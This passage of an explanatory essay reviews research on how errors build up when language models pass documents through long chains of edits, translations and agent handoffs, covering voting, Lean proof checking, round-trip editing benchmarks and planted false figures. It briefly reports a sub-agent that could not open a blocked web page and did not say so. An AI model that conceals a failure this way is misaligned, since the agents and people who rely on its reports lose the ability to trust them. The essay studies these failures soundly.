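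In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a single model had to write out the whole solution, and the leading models of the time rarely managed more than five or six disks.

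Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only what it needed for that move. Their system kept sampling answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the correct answer has a probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For answers that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results:

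| Lead needed to win (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 99% |

Requiring a four-vote lead takes only about four calls per move on average, because the correct answer usually gets every vote. The calculation assumes that separate calls make unrelated mistakes. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discarded answers with warning signs such as a broken format, since a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. It completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that did not reason at length before answering.

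The voting method works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model chooses the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to 16%. More votes would lower it further. This kind of voting would not correct the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept repeating in Bradley's test.

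Towers of Hanoi also has advantages that most document work lacks. The researchers could define each step in advance, the position of the disks contained everything the next call needed, and the system could count votes by exact match. To vote on summaries in a chain, a system would first need a rule for deciding which summaries agree.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of networks in which one agent can soundly certify another's claim. The paper notes that the Hanoi system has a similar structure, but that its voting relies on random repetition rather than certain proof. The theory excludes general debate between models because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

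### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, without relying on votes, if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in enough detail for such checks. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running one of its Claude models wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error and nobody checked them, the chance that all were sound would be less than one in 10¹²⁸.

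An exact checker such as Lean changes the calculation because it rejects a wrong proof before it reaches the next step, and an agent tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a theorem takes 1/p attempts on average, and n theorems take n/p. At a success rate of 10%, 29,500 theorems would need about 295,000 attempts. Failed attempts use time and computing power in proportion to the length of the chain. The project can still fail if the agents never find a proof for some theorem.

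A slightly unreliable checker gives a very different result. Suppose it accepts every correct output and a share f of wrong ones, and agents keep trying until it accepts something. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If half of all attempts are correct and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. A chain of 100 steps then has a 37% chance of success. An exact checker accepts no wrong outputs, so any chain the agents finish is correct, however many steps it has.

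Lean also removes much of the danger from shared mistakes. Even if a thousand agents accept the same false argument, their agreement doesn't help it pass. The checker could contain a bug, but the kernel, the part that does the checking, is small. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

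Even with checking in place, Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could use the tree to find an unproved statement or build on a proved one without reading its proof. Each handoff therefore passed on an exact statement that Lean had already checked, whereas the supplier's chain passed on a summary that the next model had to interpret and trust.

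*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led and the others helped, sharing their work through an ordinary database. The agents had to prove 60 statements, including the theorem, and a grader checked each proof. Anthropic supplied the statements and 47 lemmas, or smaller theorems, from the earlier proof. The new proof was a seventh as long as the original.

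The largest of these projects also shows that a long chain can contain errors and still reach a correct result. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, took about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the argument into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles, mostly minor ones such as typing mistakes, wrong table entries and missing conditions. It also found 34 departures from the published argument that were more serious and needed resolving. The theorem was still true, although the pⁿ model would have counted any one of those errors as a failure.

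Lean can prove that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but it can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. When an OpenAI model proved part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics, five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the actual problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language.

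A translation between ordinary language and Lean can go wrong even when the Lean proof is valid. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes an example from OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

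A program could also check parts of the supplier's chain exactly. It can confirm that 1 April is 30 days after 2 March, that a quoted sentence appears in the notice, and that the words "unless otherwise agreed" are still in the final instruction. But before it can count the days, someone has to decide whether "notification" means when the notice is sent or when it arrives.

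## What repeated editing and retelling do to a text

A program can check an edited notice for particular words or dates, but it usually can't tell whether the rest of the edit is right, because nobody has written out the correct result for comparison. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, got around this by having a model make an edit and then reverse it. A model that makes no mistakes ends with the original document, so any difference in content is damage.

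The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. It contains 310 sets of real working documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, with five to ten pairs of editing instructions for each.

### A ledger, split and merged

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model has to split the ledger into separate files by expense category and then, in a fresh session, merge those files into one ledger in date order. It no longer has the original, so if an entry went missing during the split, the merge can't restore it. If the model copied 120 dollars as 210, the wrong amount will probably reach the merged ledger too.

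A program then compares the merged ledger with the original. For each field, the researchers wrote a parser that breaks a document into parts and a scoring rule that weights those parts. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms or listing the ingredients in another order does not.

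General-purpose similarity measures were a poor substitute for the parsers. On documents that ended up close to their original length, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers' scores. Both model judges and embeddings tended to overrate damaged documents, because a ledger with a few wrong amounts still looks much like the original.

Round-trip scores can also be too high. A model may do only part of an edit, which leaves less to undo. The researchers had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 edits, and it judged 16.7% of them incomplete. The method also excludes irreversible edits such as summarising, where a chain might most easily lose an exception. When an edit would otherwise destroy information, such as the original order of sections, the researchers often had the model record that information in a separate file.

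### The damage after 20 edits

In the main experiment, each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits, and every trip started from the result of the one before. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
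| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Even with the best models, roughly a quarter of the content was missing or wrong, although the exact figure depends on how the parsers weight each part. A short test would not have predicted some of these results. For example, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

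The field made a large difference. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after ten round trips, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Python was the only one of the 52 fields where most models reached that score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT 5.2 did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. One possible reason is that developers can train models on code and similar material by checking the answers automatically.

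The averages fall smoothly, but individual documents often survive several round trips intact before one does serious damage. Drops of at least 10 points in one trip accounted for between 81% and 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. More than half of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one such drop, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A few clean edits are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe. A 10-point drop may come from several mistakes in the same rewrite.

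Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. To separate the two, the researchers counted a document's parts before and after editing. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and a score of 75, deletion accounts for 10 of the 25 lost points and alteration for the other 15. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet.

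The count misses some deletions, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the total unchanged. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, deletions made up between 28% and 43% of failures, depending on the model. The contrast between weak and strong models may therefore be smaller than it appears from the count.

Alterations are harder to notice than deletions. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends checking the word count of documents that shouldn't change. That would catch a missing ledger page, but not an amount changed from 120 to 210.

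### Longer documents, extra files and tools

To test the effect of length, the researchers gave GPT 5.4 documents of different sizes from five fields. After one round trip, 10,000-token documents scored 7 points lower than 1,000-token documents. After ten, the longer documents scored 59.9 and the shorter ones 91.4, a gap of 31.5 points.

The penalty for length grew with the number of round trips, but less than proportionally, so "snowballing", Laban and colleagues' term for this effect, seems too strong. Across all the sizes, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. If every trip had added another 0.7, the total after ten would have been 7.

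Unneeded files also did more harm after repeated round trips. In the main experiment, each document came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the edits didn't require. For the ledger, this included a chart of accounts and the organisation's expenses policy. Removing this material had little effect on three of four GPT models after one round trip and raised the fourth's score by 3.3 points. After ten round trips, it raised all four scores, by 2.8 to 8.4 points.

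Models in the main experiment had to write out whole files, so every edit put even the unaffected parts of a document at risk. When the researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running Python code, the final scores fell by an average of 6 points, with GPT 5.4 losing 3. The tools should have reduced the risk by letting a model change one line and leave the rest alone, but the models often rewrote files by hand anyway. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, compared with 45% for GPT 5.4. The models also had to process two to five times as much input when they used tools.

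Stricter software might do better. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that confines each change to a short span of a manuscript and keeps it only if the document still compiles and passes a check of its evidence. In a stress test on 24 short manuscripts, the system raised a score for document preservation from 0 to 1. But the test used ready-made corrections rather than a model's own edits, and the approach is better suited to small changes than to tasks like splitting a ledger by category, which affects every entry.

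The problem extends beyond plain text. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on files in their native formats, and the agents' performance fell substantially on tasks that required tracking earlier changes and preserving a document's structure.

### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of its score on the first round trip and had 71.5% after ten. If it had kept 94.3% on every trip, it would have had about 56% (0.943¹⁰) after ten. All 19 models did better than this kind of extrapolation predicts.

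| Round trips | GPT 5.4's score at a constant rate of loss | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 58.7 |

The last row comes from a separate run of 100 edits. Constant compounding works well for two round trips and badly for 50.

This is probably partly because the average combines documents with different rates of loss. A mixture of easy and difficult documents can make a chain seem to become more reliable in the same way. Suppose half the documents keep everything on every trip and the other half keep 88.6% of what remains. The average after one trip is 94.3%, as with GPT 5.4. After ten trips it is 65%, although no document's rate of loss has changed. If every document kept 94.3% on each trip, it would be 56%.

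Repetition also slows the loss. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the researchers had to reuse some, and repeating an edit does much less harm than making a new one. In a test with one set of documents from each of 50 fields, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten round trips with the same edit and 66.9 after ten with varied edits. If splitting the ledger loses the entries that fit no category, a second split can't lose them again. But repetition doesn't fully explain the slowing, because each document had at least five different edits and the loss was already slowing during the first five trips.

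Damage can also make further damage less likely. A ledger that has lost half its entries is shorter, and GPT 5.4 preserved short documents better. Some later instructions were also impossible to carry out because they referred to parts of the document that were gone.

Some of the damage was temporary. GPT 5.4's losses added up to 32.7 points per run, but its average final score was 28.5 points below the maximum, so later trips must have recovered about 4 points. For example, a model can repair a broken format or correct an amount that conflicts with a total elsewhere in the file.

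None of this stopped the decline. GPT 5.4 lost another 7.5 points over the last 50 of its 100 edits, by which time every instruction had been used several times.

### How far the results apply

Microsoft later published a clarification of the paper. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which a model repeatedly edits documents with little human checking. The test does not measure task completion, user satisfaction or a model's overall ability. Microsoft puts the loss at 19% to 34% for strong models and below 1% for Python, and says production systems can reduce such errors by verifying each result and using tools designed for the field.

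That is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of those systems. A system that compared every new ledger with the previous one could catch many of the deletions and wrong amounts. Someone would still have to build that comparison for each kind of document, as the researchers did for their 52 fields.

Reversing each edit serves only to make the damage measurable. Few people would split a ledger and merge it again ten times in a row, but each half of a round trip is an edit that someone might plausibly request. A user who made 20 edits without reversing any could lose just as much and have no original to compare with the result.

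The scores also become outdated quickly. GPT 5.4, which scored 71.5, came out in March 2026, 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, which scored 14.7. If that trend has continued, newer models will lose less than the ones tested.

### Retelling a story through translation

DELEGATE-52 uses precise instructions with one correct result. Translation and paraphrase give a model more freedom, because the wording has to change while the meaning should stay the same. Small changes in meaning can build up over successive versions, which is called drift.

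In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news report into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver is fined after slabs fall off the lorry on a bend and write off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth version, a bus is fined $50,000 after a rock falls off it. By the fiftieth, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock has hit it, and there has been an explosion. In the hundredth, the compensation goes to a small car.

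The number 50,000 appears in every retelling, but first as the value of a car, then as a fine, and then as a payment. A program that checked only whether the number was still there would have missed these changes.

To measure this kind of change, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each new version into separate claims and check them against the original. Like the definitions of hallucination, this score covers only the claims a text makes, so it detects the explosion but not omissions.

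On news articles, accuracy fell four to six times as steeply with Thai as with French, depending on the model. German and Dutch were close to French, while Vietnamese and Chinese were between French and Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models do worse with languages less like English or less common in their training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because French, German and Dutch are both more like English and more common in training data.

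Mixing models did not reliably help. When the software picked Llama or Mistral 7B at random for each translation, the French chains did slightly worse than either model alone. With Thai, the mixed chains did better than Mistral alone but much worse than Llama alone. We would expect this if the stronger model can't restore what the weaker one has lost.

Adding languages led to very low accuracy within a few iterations. In chains that passed through both French and Thai before returning to English, only 6.3% of the claims were still accurate after ten iterations, and 4% after 100. When the chains also included Chinese and German, the figures were 5.4% and 4%. Each iteration of these longer chains contained five translations instead of three, so the small difference doesn't show that the variety of languages itself does harm.

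A lower temperature and a stricter prompt both slowed the distortion in translation chains. At a temperature close to zero, Llama's accuracy dipped during the first two French iterations and then stayed stable, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Near zero, there is so little randomness that a text unchanged by one round trip will usually stay unchanged in later ones, including any errors it already contains. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details preserved more of the original than a simple request to translate.

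The researchers tested each constraint on only 30 articles. The models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates of distortion probably don't apply to current leading models. But repeated rephrasing in English also reduced accuracy, so the distortion was not specific to translation. The chains that combined three models lost the most accuracy.

### Telephone games and attractors

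Psychologists have studied retelling since at least 1932, when Frederic Bartlett introduced experiments in which people pass information along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They gave six models 20 texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain had 50 steps and used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something inspired by it, or continue it.

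One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It denied that the two had ever been friends and ended in a string of insults. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it had become a calm explanation of why the writer needed to end the friendship. When the model was told to continue the text instead of rephrasing it, the chain ended with a tribute to a dear friend who had died.

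The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was. They then fitted a straight line to predict a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × starting value,

where I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads towards a fixed level,

L = I / (1 − s).

This level is the attractor. Its strength is 1 − s, where s is the slope. When the slope is zero, the strength is 1 and the starting value does not affect the result.

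Positivity is scored from −1 to 1. If, for example, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after a second. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then 0.56. Both move towards the same mildly positive tone.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero, and were stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. The direction of change could depend on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

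As in DELEGATE-52, the result after one step could predict the final outcome poorly. When each model repeatedly wrote a new text inspired by the previous one, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine steps.

Some of this movement may come from the choice of starting texts rather than the models' preferences. Perez and colleagues deliberately chose texts with extreme scores. If a text scores as very difficult because of one unusually long sentence, almost any rewrite will bring it closer to the average, which would make the attractors look stronger than they are. This wouldn't explain why some models lengthened texts while others shortened them, which is better evidence that each model has its own tendencies. As a further check, they estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone, which predicted the results after 50 steps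 reasonably well.

Training seems to affect the attractors. For two models, the versions trained to follow instructions settled on shorter but more difficult texts than the versions without this training. Perez and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, in which chains of models favoured some of the same content that human chains do, including gender stereotypes and information about threats.

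### Why drift has a direction

Retellings move towards a common level, whereas purely random errors would make them scatter. A 2007 result about human learning by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish suggests why. They analysed chains in which each learner infers a hypothesis from the previous learner's output and then produces data for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities. Over many generations, the chance that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

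The proof is short. If one learner holds hypothesis h, the probability that the next adopts h′ is

T(h′ | h) = Σ p(h′ | d) × p(d | h),

where the sum runs over all the data d that the first learner might produce. Suppose the hypotheses already occur in proportion to the prior, p(h). The probability of h′ in the next generation is then

Σ T(h′ | h) × p(h) = Σ p(h′ | d) × p(d) = p(h′),

where the first sum is over hypotheses and the second over data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. As long as any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, a chain that starts elsewhere ends up there too.

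Suppose the supplier meant the 30 days in its notice to run from sending. Each model in a long chain starts out 80% confident that such periods run from receipt, and rewrites the sentence for the next model. The table shows how likely a model is to read the deadline as running from receipt, depending on how often the wording points to what its writer meant.

| Models in the chain | Wording 90% reliable | Wording 99% reliable |
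|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% |
| 50 | 80% | 76% |

Clearer wording greatly slows the drift in meaning but doesn't change the end result. After passing through 50 models, the text reflects what the models were already likely to write more than what the supplier meant.

Real chains violate several of the assumptions. Language models don't necessarily update by Bayes' rule, and Perez and colleagues chose to measure attractors partly to avoid assuming that models have priors as people do. The steps often involve different tasks, such as extracting a date and drafting an instruction. Some steps may also have access to the original document, which keeps the reading closer to the source. A chain of three models may be much too short to reach its long-run state.

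Low temperature breaks the assumption that learners choose at random. If every model in the example always picked the more probable reading, the chain with 90% reliable wording would settle at an even split between the two readings. With 75% reliable wording, every model would choose receipt regardless of the sentence's wording. Removing the randomness can therefore reduce the influence of the models' shared expectation or let it determine every reading.

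The theory also assumes that all the learners have the same prior. Suppose models that give an 80% prior probability to the deadline running from receipt alternate with models that give it 20%. If the wording is 90% reliable, the first kind of model will, in the long run, read the deadline as running from receipt 59% of the time, and the second kind 41% of the time. The opposing tendencies partly cancel out, and the last model to read the text has the most influence. When Perez and colleagues mixed Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models.

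A text halfway between two models' tendencies isn't necessarily closer to what the author wrote. Mixing models also helps only if their tendencies differ. In Arbel and Hoffman's test, six models all missed the same unconventional clauses, so passing a contract among them would probably do little to protect its most unusual terms.

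## How errors change as they pass between agents

As models pass along the contents of a contract, its unusual terms can disappear even if no model misreads them. Each model selects and compresses part of what it has read, often leaving out qualifications and where claims came from. The next model interprets this version and fills the gaps with its own expectations.

The supplier's notice went through two such handoffs.

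| Handoff | What the sender passed on | What it left out | What the receiver added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction to summary | The date 1 April | The 30-day period, the day of arrival and the exception | The supplier requires the figures by that date |
| Summary to instruction | The supplier requires revised figures by 1 April | The date was another model's calculation | The figures must be final, and the supplier will refuse late ones |

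The first handoff caused most of the problem because it passed on only a date, without indicating that the notice allowed another. The summarising model then attributed that date to the supplier, so the drafting model could not distinguish the supplier's words from a model's inference.

### Details that never reach the next agent

A condition can stop being binding after a handoff even though the text still mentions it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where one agent had correctly found an unmet condition that should block an action, and varied only the handoff to the agent that would act. When the handoff kept the condition in its original form, it survived every time. When the handoff compressed the condition or folded it into a plan, it often became a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and ignore. For example, "do not send the figures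 until finance approves them" might become "finance approval is pending", and a program that only searched for the word "approval" would miss the change.

Other details disappear. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, a lead agent passes the coding to sub-agents. One build had to review a contract that arrived in a field called "file_data". The lead agent didn't pass on the field's name, so the finished code looked for the contract under three other names and never found it. Losses of this kind affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). This is a lower bound, because the researchers attributed the error to the sub-agent if the lead agent passed on the name only after the code was written. On compliance reviews, builds with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because a lead agent that forgets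 a field name may make other mistakes too.

Agents also leave out evidence when they don't yet understand why it matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) placed agents in simulated worlds with rules they had to learn over several "lives". Some agents kept their full history, while others left only a note for a successor. With only notes, models lost between 19% and 48% of what they gained from their history. After eight generations, the agents with notes had reached the level that agents with a full history reached after about four lives. There was no such loss in worlds that a model could learn within two lives or could not learn at all. Most of the loss came from compressing the history repeatedly rather than once. If a pattern takes several lives to see, an early note-writer has no reason to record the evidence for it. Similarly, the extraction model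 could not know that a later model would need to say what happens to late figures.

Agents also need to report failures. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead agent that asked another to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. The site barred automated visitors, so the second agent could not open the page, but it did not report this. The lead agent kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. In document work, "no exceptions found" and "could not open the attachment" call for different responses, and a blank field could mean either.

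### Asking before acting

A receiver could ask about a gap instead of filling it. *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes that agents check each incoming message and, if they find a problem, ask a short question before continuing. Its classification of handoff errors, based on 824 annotated cases, gives an idea of how often this might help. Damaged intermediate results made up 36.8% of the errors, missing content 29.1%, unclear references 27.3%, and mismatches between the task and the agent's role 6.8%.

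A receiver may notice missing content or an unclear reference. A damaged result is harder to detect because it may look complete, as the date 1 April did.

The question also has to reach an agent that can answer it. In Gao, Wang and colleagues' *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how models delegate, the receiving model gets only the text of its subtask and its own standing instructions, not the earlier conversation. If the drafting model asked the summarising model about exceptions, the summarising model would not have that information either, and it would have to come from the notice. *AgentAsk* therefore recommends fixing a problem at its source. Each question adds delay and another model call, so its design keeps the exchanges brief and limits them to messages that seem to need clarification.

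### A false figure in a four-agent chain

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents and tracked what happened to them. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output before the analyst received it, shifting sums of money by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

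In one illustration, a false figure of $71.2 billion replaces Boeing's true cost of goods sold, $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer agent attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer agent approves the reasoning. To find the error, a reader would then have to trace the explanation back through the calculation to the false figure.

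Two checkers examined the text after each step. GPT-4o judged whether claims looked suspicious but did not see the correct figures, and a simple program compared numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o without references | Program with references |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

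Singh and Pawar conclude that the false figures became harder to detect as they changed form. That is probably part of the explanation, but some figures had also dropped out of the text, so no checker could have found them. In a later run of the chain with another model and no checks, 92% of the false figures were still in the analyst's text, 66% in the writer's and 61% in the final report. The count included only the false numbers themselves, so it would have missed any that survived only as a growth rate.

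### Did the timing of the checks matter?

In that later experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the chain. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs.

| Result | No checks | One final check | Checks at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
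| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether one happens at all. But the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The 58.4% is therefore effectively a second measurement of the chain without checks. A fair test of timing would send the report back to the writer after the final check, with a list of wrong figures. In the earlier experiment, the program still flagged 67.1% of the false figures at the last step, so a final check followed by a correction might have removed many of them.

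The checks at the handoffs also had the advantage of reference figures, so they only had to compare numbers and needed no judgement. The result is good evidence that exact checks against correct answers can stop errors early. It is much weaker evidence that a model can stop them by checking another model's summary without such figures.

The three checks also did not work independently. The first caught 75.4% of the false figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%, so the shares that escaped were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If each check had the same chance of catching a figure whatever the others had done, the share that escaped all three would be

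0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

In fact, all three together caught 76.9% and missed 23.1%, more than twice as many. The second and third checks found almost nothing that the first had missed. All three used the same program, so they could all miss a figure in an unusual format. Repeating a check has the same weakness as taking a vote among models that share mistakes.

Singh and Pawar compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% of false figures that reached the final report, and attribute the gap to rounding and changes of format. The two numbers measure different things, because a false figure can pass every check and still be cut when the writer shortens the text. If the uncaught 23.1% had survived as often as figures did in the chain without checks, 14% would have remained, which is close to the 16.2% they found.

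The 89.3% escape rate at the last handoff also overstates how hard it is to catch errors in prose. By then, only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text, so the third check caught about 43% of those it could have found. Errors were still harder to catch in the writer's prose than at the earlier handoffs, where the first check caught 78% and the second 74% by the same measure.

The later checks can still be useful despite this overlap. The first check had already flagged most of the figures that the second caught, but the analyst had repeated them anyway, so the second correction may have been what removed them. Singh and Pawar recommend putting resources into the first check, but they did not run a chain with only that check.

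The checks added about 0.9 seconds in total, and only one of 266 interventions flagged a correct figure. The main drawback was gaps in the report. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one. This may explain part of the lower quality score, but the score is a rough measure. The two chains whose output no check could change differed by 0.28 points, more than half of the 0.51-point gap between the final-check chain and the chain with checks at every handoff. The score also didn't measure whether the figures were true.

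### A chain in which errors shrank

Other chains have become more accurate by some measures as they went on. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer, then wrote its own version. The researchers broke the answers into claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on its similarity to reference facts and a judge model's verdict. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

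These scores are not error rates; answers about photosynthesis, for example, had a hallucination score of 0.265 but a factual accuracy of 0.906. In the three-agent chains, accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even as the hallucination score also fell. The study tracked individual claims to find out why. Agents corrected 35.2% of them and made another 19.4% less wrong, but they also deleted 11.4% and spoiled or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been right. An agent that rewrites cautiously can therefore lower the hallucination score by leaving claims out.

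The drop in the score also combines the effect of position in the chain with the effect of switching models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems always to have come first and Llama 3 70B always third, since each model's overall average equals the average for that position. Llama may simply score lower in any position. Separate runs varied the order, which gives a better idea of the chain's own effect. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, compared with GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 in first place. Coming last therefore lowered GPT-5.3's score by 0.08 to 0.09. The rest of the 0.15 drop probably came from switching models.

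The contrast with the financial chain may come from what the agents could see. An agent that has the original question and all the earlier answers can notice when a later answer has drifted from them. Singh and Pawar's writer agent had only the analyst's text, so by the data-processing inequality it could not recover information about the filing that this text had lost.

But the earlier material in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains gave later agents no reliable source to check against. The question did not contain the facts about photosynthesis, and the first answer contained the errors. When a later agent corrected a claim, it must have relied largely on what it had learned in training. Agents can correct textbook science this way, but not a detail such as Boeing's costs in one year.

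The experiments differ in other ways too. The financial errors were deliberate and mostly plausible, while the others arose naturally, so a different model may have been less likely to make the same ones. The financial agents turned figures into calculations and then into prose, while the agents in the other experiments rewrote the same kind of answer. The financial chain used one model throughout. Nobody has yet changed only the agents' access to earlier material. Giving Singh and Pawar's reviewer the company filing would be a simple way to start.

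### Predicting how far an error will travel

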